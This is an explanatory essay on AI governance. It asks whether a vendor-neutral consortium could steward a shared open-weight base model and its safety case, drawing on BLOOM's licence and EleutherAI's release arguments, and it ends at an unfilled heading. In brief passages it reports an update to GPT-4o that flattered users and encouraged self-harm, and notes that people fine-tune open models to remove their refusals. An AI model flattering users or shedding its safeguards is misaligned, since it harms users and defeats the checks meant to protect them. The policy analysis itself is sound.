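# Could a vendor-neutral consortium steward a shared base model and its safety case?

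## What a consortium would have to decide about a shared model

A base model is a large neural network given general training on text, code and other data but not yet adapted to a particular task, product or set of values. Chatbots and coding assistants are built on base models. Usually one company trains the model, decides who may use it and is responsible for what goes wrong. Several organisations could instead pool money, data and computing power to train one base model together, then each build their own products on it. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition and the AI Alliance's Project Tapestry are attempts at this from 2026.

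The steward of a shared model is the body with the right to make decisions about the model and its documentation. In a company, managers make those decisions, but the members of a consortium have different businesses and must first agree on who decides. The most important of the decisions is irreversible.

### How developers train, adapt and release a base model

Pre-training starts with a network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. The developers split a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over trillions of tokens, the predictions come to reflect grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

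Suppose a non-profit consortium of nine organisations trains a base model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in every prediction. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run needs 12.5 million chip-hours and costs $25 million. At two bytes per parameter, the finished weights take up 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

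A base model continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers and on human ratings of its answers, and add safety measures. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it kept the previous version's base model and credited the gains mainly to post-training, according to *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. A steward that tests only the base model will therefore miss some of what the model can do after others post-train it.

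Once the weights are public, other people make modified versions, called derivatives, by fine-tuning the shared base for a language or profession or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed developers from 14 open projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*. They note that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little outside collaboration before release. A consortium would collaborate during pre-training, which is the most expensive stage and the one where developers have the least practice in sharing control.

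### Why nobody can recall open weights

Open weights are model parameters that anyone may download, run and modify. The term is looser than "open source", whose definition the Open Source Initiative maintains. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none came with the data recipe that the Initiative asks for.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a faulty version. OpenAI did so in 2025, after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that episode with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop offering it, but existing copies would keep working.

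Copies of a published model also spread fast. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded and reposted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

A developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the correction helps only where downstream developers adopt it. Anyone with the weights can also switch off the filters around a model or train away its refusals, and Casper and colleagues report thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned for that purpose.

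Supporters and critics of open release agree that it is irreversible. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a defence of open models by Thinking Machines, which develops them, concedes this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells closed models, argues that capable open models become harder to control because their release cannot be undone, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

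### The economic argument for a consortium

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* (April 2026) that rising costs will force companies to train open models together. He assumes that frontier models will keep improving, so a company will earn more by selling its best model and lose more by giving it away. The cost of training a relevant model is also rising from millions of dollars to billions. Lambert expects many companies to keep releasing small open models, but fewer and fewer to release open models near the frontier. Meta had already shifted its attention away from its open Llama models, and the Chinese start-ups Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai looked financially precarious. Even Nvidia might pull back if its open models began to compete with its largest customers, rivals cut into its chip profits, or it decided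 to keep its chips for its own closed model.

Companies that depend on open models would then look for a way to secure their supply. Lambert writes that many would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium works. If a frontier model costs $1 billion, those shares are $100 million and $20 million. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) also puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions. The $25 million for the example consortium covers only chip rental for one successful run, not staff, data, experiments or failed runs, and the model is smaller than the leading open ones.

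Outsiders get open weights for free, so members would need another reason to pay. According to Lambert, they would be paying for some say over development, such as model sizes, and for early access, so that their tools are ready first. Early access is worth more the longer it lasts, so members would have a commercial reason, unrelated to safety, to delay public release.

Lambert opens the post by admitting to hating consortia, and by default expects the idea "will fail", because training demands close integration of every part and a team that pursues its own vision instead of trying to serve every possible user. This is a serious objection to training by committee, but it has less force against a consortium that hands the training to one team and keeps the decisions about release, testing and terms.

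The forecast is also some way from coming true. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert reports few signs that companies are leaving the training business, and cites $26 billion for Nvidia's spending on open models. Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Lambert expects the forecast to take years to come true, so none of this refutes it, but "inevitable" is a strong word for it.

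Open-weight models are for now only months behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of each open model, so the measure excludes unreleased closed models. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177. The gap is somewhat wider in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI that ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open model in that field. A consortium that kept pace with these releases would be permanently publishing abilities that were at the closed frontier earlier the same year.

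### What a safety case contains

Before a step like that, a steward should be able to explain why it thinks the model is safe enough. Engineers in other industries write this explanation as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and makers of cars and medical systems have since adopted it.

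For the example consortium, a fragment of one might read:

- Claim: with its weights open to anyone, the model does not give people without biological training significant new help in making a pathogen.
- Argument: the developers kept the relevant material out of pre-training, and outside specialists who trained the model further on such material could not raise it above what existing public tools offer.
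- Evidence: records of the data filtering, the specialists' report, and test results for the public tools.

A real case would have many such claims, arranged to support one overall objective. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an objective that would keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below 10⁻⁷. The reader of a safety case starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. Besides listing completed tests, the developer must explain why passing them means that the risk is acceptable.

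Open weights cause trouble for the part of a safety case that states the setting in which the model will be used. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the public reaches the model through the developer's servers, a monitor flags suspicious use, and the case allows a margin for later improvements in prompting and for further training. Once improvements use up the margin, the developer must write a new case. A consortium that has published its weights can also write a new case, but it cannot withdraw the model if that case fails. It also doesn't control the setting, so it can only list assumptions of use, the conditions that users must meet for its safety claims to hold, and leave each user to argue the rest of the case, much as companies do when they put Linux into safety-critical machines.

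Safety cases have critics even in the industries that rely on them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that a poor case gives false assurance. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well the method works, although most practitioners think it works. Their remedy is to have the developer write the case, an independent party review it, and a board or regulator decide. In a consortium, the same nine organisations might easily fill all three roles.

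### Staged release and vendor neutrality

Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision at each one. A developer might start with internal use, then add selected testers, then offer hosted access, and publish the weights last. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change course.

GLM-5.3 was released in such a sequence. Selected security partners tried it first in controlled settings, according to Tse and colleagues. ChinaTechNews reported in *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service had access by 15 August 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) that Z.ai opened the model to developers through a hosted interface on 19 August and published the weights on 28 August, after two extra weeks of safety evaluation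 prompted by the model's skill in cybersecurity. Tse and colleagues present this as an example for others, but Z.ai is a co-author of their framework, and two weeks is not long for outsiders to discover anything surprising.

A consortium is vendor-neutral if its rules prevent any single supplier from deciding alone, but its members will still have their own interests. Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its view of open weights: chipmakers gain from every additional model that needs chips, while laboratories that sell access to closed models have more to lose. Voting rules may also fail to prevent one supplier from controlling a decision. A supplier with one vote in nine that pays for most of the computing can stop the next training run by withdrawing its funding.

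### Four decisions, and who may make each

A consortium that stewards a shared model has to decide how the model is released, how its safety is evaluated, what uses are acceptable and who is liable for harm. Different bodies can make these decisions, but if the charter does not say who makes each one, the consortium will probably have to work that out during a dispute.

The consortium would have to decide when to release the weights, in what stages, and who can halt the process. Tse and colleagues propose three zones: full release where the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, restricted or staged release where it is tolerable only with safeguards, and suspension where it is unacceptable. Somebody still has to assign the model to a zone. If the example consortium decides by simple majority, with one vote per member, five members can publish over the objections of four. If it requires unanimity,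 any one member can block release. Either rule is hard to enforce unless the consortium also controls access to the weights. According to a news report excerpted on Slashdot, Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release, but the WizardLM 2 team published without that approval. If all nine consortium members keep full copies of the weights, any of them could do the same.

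The steward must decide which safety tests to run, who runs them and which results would stop a release. Tse and colleagues argue that testers should measure what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the weights by further training, since the published model's behaviour is only a starting point. They would also match the effort to how the model compares with the closed frontier, with light checks for a model well below it and much heavier ones for a model that matches or exceeds it. That is sensible, but it gives members who are in a hurry a reason to prefer a comparison that makes the model look further behind, so they should probably not choose the comparison alone.

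Acceptable-use terms are licence or contract terms that forbid certain uses. They can be narrow. Z.ai lets companies modify GLM-5.3 and use it commercially, and requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service, IT之家 reports. A consortium that adopted a broader prohibition, such as a ban on weapons work, could not call its model open source under the Open Source Initiative's criteria, which rule out discrimination against fields of endeavour. Enforcement is also weak. According to Tse and colleagues, use restrictions are often missing from the derivatives people upload to hosting platforms. So besides writing the terms, a consortium has to decide who will look for violations and who will pay for a lawsuit.

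If the model or a derivative of it causes harm, those liable might include the non-profit, its nine members, the company that modified the model and the company that put it into a product. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility for harmful modifications after release as unsettled. In the European Union, much depends on who counts as the provider, which the AI Act defines as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The members can agree by contract how to split the costs among themselves, but legislatures and courts decide whom an injured outsider may sue.

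## BigScience and BLOOM: consensus decisions and a licence with use restrictions

BigScience was a research collaboration, mostly of volunteers, that trained a large base model called BLOOM and published its weights in July 2022. It shared control over pre-training among hundreds of people, which few projects have tried. It was not a legal entity, and it tried to make decisions by consensus.

### A supercomputer, a coordinator and 1,200 volunteers

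The project grew out of spare capacity on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. In late 2020 Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing AI models, began talking to GENCI and IDRIS, the two French public bodies behind the machine. Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) recount in *BigScience* that Jean Zay had close to 2,700 GPUs, the chips used for training, and that the talks soon turned to a language model of about 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models in private, with no oversight from other researchers or the people the models were most likely to hurt. The request for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values.

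Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022) puts the grant at an estimated €3 million. A Nature article reposted in Machine Learning Times' *Open-Source Language AI Challenges Big Tech's Models* (2022) values the computing time at $7 million. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, or about 2% of what the example consortium would need. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, estimate that the final run caused only about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing on Jean Zay, with the rest coming from trial runs, evaluation and other processes.

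More than 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could trace a direct contribution to the published results for 365 of them, and their map of where contributors lived shows 308 people in 38 countries. The project started with ten proposed working groups and ended with thirty, whose subjects included model design, data, evaluation, ethics and law. Each group had chairs, who held regular calls with one another. Some groups did work that was not needed for BLOOM, for example on historical texts, because the organisers wanted participants to benefit their own research.

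Members asked several times whether BigScience should become a legal entity. It never did, mainly because setting one up would have taken too long. Because the project stayed informal, employees of technology companies could join without formal approval from their managers. But its informality also deterred companies whose lawyers have a strong say in such decisions, and left the project unable to pay contributors or cover any expense besides computing.

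### How consensus worked, and who acted when it was too slow

Before a BigScience decision went ahead, participants were supposed to address every concern from people who were directly affected or had relevant expertise. This process differs from both majority voting and unanimity, either of which the nine members of the example consortium could adopt. The chairs had to make sure that other groups knew when a decision that concerned them was under discussion. Most discussion was in writing so that people on every continent could take part, although Akiki and colleagues found live meetings better for subtle points.

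This rule works well enough for decisions that affect few people. If one group wants a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, the people who have to train the model can object, and somebody can run another experiment. It is less clear what the rule means for publishing the weights, which affects everyone, including people outside the project. Akiki and colleagues also don't explain who judged whether a concern had been answered well enough, and that person has most of the power under such a rule.

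The project's ethical charter is a statement of shared values, such as inclusivity, reproducibility and responsibility. Volunteers drafted it in live meetings and written comments, and more people joined in once there was a draft. Participants adopted the final version by questionnaire, which left less room to discuss individual points but reached people who had no time for the meetings. *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) reprints the charter in full. The charter allows anyone who disagrees with a value to object "at appropriate times and places", but it doesn't specify what would happen after an objection.

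BigScience had the supercomputer for a limited period, so the training data had to be ready on time. The data groups did much of their work in parallel, "with more or less success", in the words of Akiki and colleagues. Ideally, they would have settled how to govern the data before looking for sources, then prepared and analysed the text, and then revised the rules in light of what they found.

When consensus was too slow for a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own resources. Two of its employees worked as programme managers, one of them full time. *Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (Ding, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) reports that BigScience filled some leadership roles by hiring through the company. Akiki and colleagues, three of whom worked at Hugging Face, think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without this support. Only 24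 participants answered the survey at the end, so it is weak evidence, but most of those who suggested changes wanted a bit more steering, earlier entry or more funding.

BigScience was less vendor-neutral than you would expect from the number of participants, because consensus was a working habit with no legal force, and Hugging Face, the organisation with paid staff, was the one that could act when time ran short. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it gained from the existence of a large one. No project rule would have stopped it from deciding alone, though that doesn't mean it overrode anybody.

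### Who decided to release BLOOM, and what they had tested

Long before anyone could test the model, BigScience had promised to publish it. Le Scao and colleagues describe the project as a collaboration "whose goal was the public release" of a large language model. The charter also committed it to open release, "taking into account the risks". Akiki and colleagues do not name any person or group that approved the release at the end of the project. In effect, the people who set the goal in early 2021 had already decided to release the model, and later participants joined on that understanding.

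Training ended on 6 July 2022, and Hugging Face announced the release on 12 July. People could download the weights and query a hosted version from that day, so the developers could not use the hosted version to see how people used the finished model before releasing the weights. However, GotchaMobi's *Open-source language AI challenges big tech’s models*, apparently another copy of the Nature article of 22 June, mentions an early release with a web application due that week. If that release happened, outsiders had about two weeks with the model before its training ended.

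Six days is very little time for evaluation. BLOOM's model card, a document describing what a model is for and where it fails, carries the date training ended. The shortened version that Pistilli and colleagues reprint names only two measures, perplexity and cross-entropy loss, which both show how well a model predicts text. It mentions other measures for specific tasks and adds that more will follow "upon completion of evaluation protocol".

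Le Scao and colleagues later reported many more results but did not date the tests, some of which may have been run after the release. BLOOM solved 15.5% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for a much smaller OpenAI model specialised in code. It translated well between widely spoken languages but very badly between Swahili and Yoruba. In an outside comparison of English-language models, it was among the best for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average.

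BigScience researchers also ran what they called a preliminary study of bias, using 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention. A model with no preference for stereotypes should choose the stereotyped sentence about half the time, and BLOOM came close to that overall. The study covered English and French, two of the model's 46 human languages, and suitable test material barely existed for most of the others.

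Le Scao and colleagues report no tests of misuse, such as measuring how much BLOOM would help someone run a disinformation campaign or whether further training could bring out more dangerous abilities. Yet the model card describes BLOOM's text as "hardly distinguishable from text written by humans" and lists disinformation and harassment among the foreseeable misuses. BLOOM was less capable than several other models of its day, so the omission may have done little harm, but a consortium that publishes a model close to the current frontier could not count on that. BigScience dealt with the risks it had listed mainly by writing a licence.

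### What the licence allows and forbids

The BigScience Responsible AI License (RAIL) is dated 19 May 2022, almost seven weeks before training ended, so the drafters could not base it on tests of the finished model (BigScience, 2022). According to Le Scao and colleagues, they worked from the charter and from the uses and limitations described in the model card. The licence covers the weights, and the source code is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence.

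The definitions in clause 1 are broad. A derivative can be a fine-tuned copy or a new model trained on BLOOM's output to imitate it. Offering the model as a hosted service counts as distributing it.

Clauses 2 and 3 give everyone a free, perpetual and irrevocable right to copy, change and distribute the model, along with a licence to any relevant patents that contributors hold. A user who sues over patents in the model loses the patent licence. No clause expressly ends the rights of a user who breaks the use restrictions. But the copyright licence is subject to the other terms, so a licensor could argue that such a user has lost it.

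Clause 4 requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same use restrictions as an enforceable provision in their own agreement, provide a copy of the licence and mark the files they have changed. They can otherwise set their own terms, including commercial ones. Clause 5 binds the user to the restrictions and requires the user to bind others to them.

An attachment lists thirteen forbidden uses:

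- Two are general: breaking any applicable law, and exploiting or harming minors.
- Five concern what people generate or spread: false information meant to harm others, personal information that could harm someone, text that does not disclose that a machine wrote it, defamation or harassment, and impersonation.
- Four concern the treatment of people: fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations, discrimination or harm based on social behaviour or personality, discrimination based on legally protected characteristics, and manipulation that exploits the vulnerabilities of a group.
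- Two rule out whole fields: medical advice and the interpretation of medical results, and uses in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum.

The list shows what worried people about language models in 2022. It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, which would fall mostly under the general ban on breaking the law. The items also differ in whether intent matters. Spreading false information is a breach only if the purpose is to harm others, but a use that has a discriminatory effect is a breach whatever its purpose, so a company could breach the discrimination item without knowing it.

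Under clause 6, the licensor claims no rights in the model's output, and users are responsible for it. Clause 7 reserves the licensor's right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The licensor could enforce these terms on a model it hosted, but a user who has the open weights can disconnect the computer from the internet and keep the old version for good. The remaining clauses disclaim all warranties and, as far as the law permits, contributors' liability to users. A company that offers its own customers a warranty must also protect the contributors against any resulting claims.

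Suppose the example consortium adopted these terms. One member fine-tunes the base model to handle correspondence and publishes the result. A start-up trains a smaller model on the fine-tuned model's answers, and an insurer uses the smaller model to reject claims with no human involved. The smaller model is a derivative, so the start-up's contract with the insurer must contain all thirteen restrictions, and the insurer would probably be breaking the restriction on automated decisions. The consortium has never dealt with the insurer and may never learn how it uses the model.

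### Whether anyone can enforce it

Anyone who wants to enforce the licence must first discover a violation, and people who run BLOOM on their own computers do not report to anyone. The charter refers to a "management framework" for overseeing use of the models, for example through the working groups, but those groups wound down soon after the release. Tse and colleagues observed that the restrictions also tend to get lost when people upload derivatives.

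It is also unclear who could sue to enforce the licence. It names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience", a group of over a thousand people with no legal entity. It also counts anyone who has rights in the model or distributes it as a licensor, which might let Hugging Face sue. A court would have to work out which of them owned which rights. It might also have to decide whether anyone owns the weights at all, because copyright protects human authorship and an algorithm produced them.

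Pistilli and colleagues acknowledge that the validity of such licences varies greatly between jurisdictions and depends on case law that is still developing. They do not study how the licences are enforced. The court cases they cite all concern open-source software. German courts and a US appeals court treated breach of a software licence as copyright infringement, while a more recent American suit against the television maker Vizio relies on contract law. They write that a copyright holder in France has to choose between a copyright claim and a contract claim. They cite no case of a RAIL licence being enforced, so a consortium that relied on one would be arguing by analogy with the software cases.

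Contract law is another route, since each distributor has its own agreement with the next user. In the insurance example, the start-up could sue the insurer for breach. But the insurer is its customer, so suing would mean paying legal fees and losing revenue.

Muñoz Ferrandis and Contractor, who promoted the licence, warn in *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* that the restrictions alone "might not be enough" against misuse of openly released models, and that the licensor decides whether and how to enforce them. BigScience had no money for legal work. A consortium with a budget and a legal entity could enforce the restrictions better, at least against companies with assets and a reputation to protect. But many such companies would comply anyway because their lawyers read licences, and the people most likely to misuse a model are also the hardest to deter.

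### The open-source objection and the reply

BLOOM's licence restricts use, so it does not meet the standard definition of open source. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, lists a later, general version, the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, as "Proprietary Free". Open Future's *Notes on BLOOM, RAIL, and openness of AI* (2022) describes such licences as a new approach that challenges established ideas of what "open" means.

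The objection is also practical. A developer who combines models with different use restrictions has to check every list, and broad bans prohibit good uses along with bad ones. A clinic that used a BLOOM derivative to explain test results to patients would probably breach the licence, even if its doctors checked the text carefully. The Linux Foundation's later OpenMDW licence for models has no such restrictions. In the European Union, use restrictions can disqualify a model from the exemptions for open-source models.

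BigScience replies in the preamble to the licence that open access has to be balanced against responsible use, because language models can cause harms such as racial discrimination. Pistilli and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face and helped to develop these tools, add an argument that depends less on the courts, which is that licences convey social norms. The GPL requires people who distribute modified software to share their changes. Programmers understand what it stands for, and most market actors respect it. If enough models carried similar use restrictions, users would come to know what developers expect of them. Pistilli and colleagues say they want to standardise how licences address ethical concerns without making everybody adopt the same values.

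The idea did spread. The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines this family of licences by their restrictions on use and the duty to pass those restrictions on, and on an undated page the Initiative counts more than 6,000 related repositories of models and code. That count reflects adoption by developers and doesn't measure whether users obeyed the licences. The comparison with the GPL is also less helpful than it looks. An outsider can often check whether a company has published its source code, and some copyright holders have gone to court over the GPL, as the cases cited by Pistilli and colleagues show. It is much harder for an outsider to see whether an insurer lets a language model reject claims.

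### What BigCode changed

Hugging Face ran the follow-up project, BigCode, with the software company ServiceNow. BigCode trained models that write computer code, the best known of which is StarCoder, released in 2023. With two named companies in the lead, outsiders could tell more easily whom to hold responsible. BigCode also published a governance card describing its structure and how it handled data and releases. Programmers could check whether the training data included their code and ask the project to remove it. Such requests work best before training, because deleting a file from the dataset does not change a model already trained on it.

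BigCode also revised the licence, releasing its *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* in December 2022. Its restrictions follow BigScience's, with additions for code models, according to BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*. According to Pistilli and colleagues, the next version also requires anyone who shares the model to keep the original model card, and anyone who shares a modified version to supply a card of the same or better quality that records the changes. BLOOM's own model card had only recommended this.

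For a shared safety case, the duty to include a model card with every derivative may be worth more than the list of forbidden uses. The base model's steward has to tell users which assumptions of use its safety claims depend on, and the card is a natural place to do so. An honest company can comply easily, and anyone can see whether a published derivative has a card. Somebody would still have to judge whether the card is as good as the original, which takes more work.

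### Who looked after BLOOM afterwards

In the release announcement, Hugging Face called BLOOM "the seed of a living family of models" and described plans to add languages, compress the model and train it to follow instructions. Some of these plans were carried out. Le Scao and colleagues report that BLOOMZ, a version fine-tuned on many tasks in many languages, did much better than the original on tasks outside its fine-tuning data.

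But BigScience had held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022, before the model was finished. Several working groups carried on to complete their projects or think about new ones. Ding and colleagues reported in 2023 that members were still collaborating, "with less intensity than before". Clause 7 of the licence was written for a licensor that issues updates, but BigScience left behind no staff, budget or organisation with a duty to issue them. Hugging Face was the obvious candidate, since it hosted the weights and had employed the programme managers, but neither the charter nor the licence gave it that duty.

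Users also exert little pressure to keep an old model in good repair. Research summarised by Linåker and colleagues found that developers on Hugging Face turn to a model when it comes out and soon move on to newer ones. Maintenance there mostly aims to improve performance, whereas maintainers of ordinary software spend more of their effort fixing bugs and adding features. A steward with a safety case would have to keep checking an old model after most people had lost interest, because some copies would still be in use. Anyone who found a dangerous fault in BLOOM could write to the contact address on its model card, a Google Groups mailing list.

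## EleutherAI: release decisions by a volunteer group

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. The group had even less formal structure than BigScience and published four base models between March 2021 and February 2022. One founder, Connor Leahy, had already faced a public argument over whether to release a model, which began when OpenAI held back GPT-2.

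### How OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI published its GPT-2 model in four sizes in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to learn from the small ones before publishing the large ones. It also wanted to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more suspicious of what they read. OpenAI was not confident about this decision and called it "an experiment" in its announcement, quoted in fast.ai's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019).

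At each stage, OpenAI published a smaller model that it could not take back, so it kept control only over the sizes it had not yet published. Four research institutions had early access to the larger models to study subjects such as bias and use by extremists. Under OpenAI's standard agreement, a partner had to report every four weeks and submit any paper for safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block the paper only on safety grounds. The agreement tightly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

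Negotiating such agreements took a lot of work, and the developer chose its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access. A consortium could set up such a board more credibly than a single company, provided the consortium's members did not fill the seats themselves.

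### One student held back and others published

Leahy (2019), then an undergraduate in Munich, describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he spent about 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money on a copy of the largest GPT-2, using chips Google lent to researchers for free. He planned to publish the weights on 1 July 2019 unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published his code and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then.

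Leahy withheld the 1.5-billion-parameter weights after a conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An earlier hour-long conversation with OpenAI staff had not changed his mind. He still stood by most of his original arguments, but he decided that somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and that researchers should by then be used to giving one another time when someone raises a safety concern.

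The model also turned out to be poor. In an *Addendum* (2019), Leahy reported that it scored 43.79 on a standard test, compared with 18.67 for OpenAI's model (lower is better). He thought it was probably less dangerous than the smallest GPT-2. He had let training and test data mix and had not properly checked how strong the model was, so people had debated its release without an accurate measure of its ability.

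In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding its 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model, a team at Brown University published its own copy. Google also donated the computing for this project, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues value at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*. They report results similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling did much of the work. The team argued that many others could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for countering machine-written text.

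OpenAI could therefore maintain its last stage only as long as every capable outsider cooperated. Leahy's restraint would have gained OpenAI less than two months even if his model had been good. Solaiman and colleagues accept that after OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, "motivated actors can still replicate results". They also complain that they largely could not find out how far other teams had got, but Gokaslan and colleagues say they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers and failed. A consortium can make its members talk to one another, but it would need a separate arrangement with outsiders who are close to building the same thing.

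A leak can also end a release stage early. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A consortium whose members all keep copies of the weights would run the same risk.

OpenAI monitored public forums until November and found people discussing misuse but little sign that they could carry it out, though it could not rule out secret use by governments. The Brown model was freely available for about three of those months. This suggests that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but we can't tell from it whether nine months of staged release would have helped if GPT-2 had been dangerous.

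### EleutherAI's reasons for release

EleutherAI first used the Google chips that Leahy still had access to. It released the two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, in March 2021. They had sat in storage for months because, as EleutherAI recalls, the volunteers forgot about them, not because of caution. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, in February 2022.

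EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* argues that some safety research needs large models and access to their weights. Researchers cannot study a model's internal workings through a chat window, and some abilities appear only at scale. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) cites papers that earlier releases had made possible, including one on how much training text models memorise. This argument also applies to frontier models, from which safety researchers would probably learn more. But it only supports giving researchers access, which a developer can do without publishing the weights. OpenAI's partner agreements were one way to do this, although they would have excluded a student like Leahy.

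Demand for this access was uneven. EleutherAI offered partly trained versions of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but later admitted that it had received no serious requests. In December 2022 it released Pythia, a family of models it had designed for studying how training works, and two papers cited Pythia within a week.

EleutherAI also argued that larger models already existed. GPT-3 had caused no catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that scale were not "world-endingly dangerous". Black and colleagues add that the most aggressive developers had stronger models of their own and would gain little from GPT-NeoX-20B. Both arguments hold only if the released model is behind the frontier. GPT-NeoX-20B was only the 13th-largest dense language model, but the only larger one the public could use was GPT-3, through OpenAI's servers. No larger model had weights that the public could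 get and run without supervision. For judging misuse, it seems more relevant to compare GPT-NeoX-20B with models the public could run this way than with all existing models.

EleutherAI's remaining argument was that others would replicate GPT-3 anyway. It claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release was done when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model was to build. The figure is rhetorical, but well-funded groups had already built similar models. GPT-NeoX-20B had been the largest freely available language model, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth, and the largest was the same size as the original GPT-3.

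Still, that took more than two years, and EleutherAI itself set out to match GPT-3's 175 billion parameters but stopped at 20 billion. Staged release is meant to provide this kind of delay. The argument that others will publish anyway also tends to be self-fulfilling, since each group that acts on it gives the next group the same excuse. A developer that is first to show something is possible can't use this argument at all.

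Black and colleagues also thought that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with a language model. That is plausible for disinformation, where money and staff matter, but less convincing for abilities such as designing a pathogen, where a few people could do enormous damage.

EleutherAI did not claim that its reasons for release applied to every model. It said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters. Black and colleagues write that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". GPT-NeoX-20B appeared more than eighteen months after GPT-3 and was about a ninth of its size. By Raschka's measure, the best open model in December 2026 was about three months behind the closed frontier. A consortium releasing models that close to the frontier could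 still appeal to researchers' need for access, but it would have much weaker grounds for the other two arguments.

### Who could decide on a Discord server

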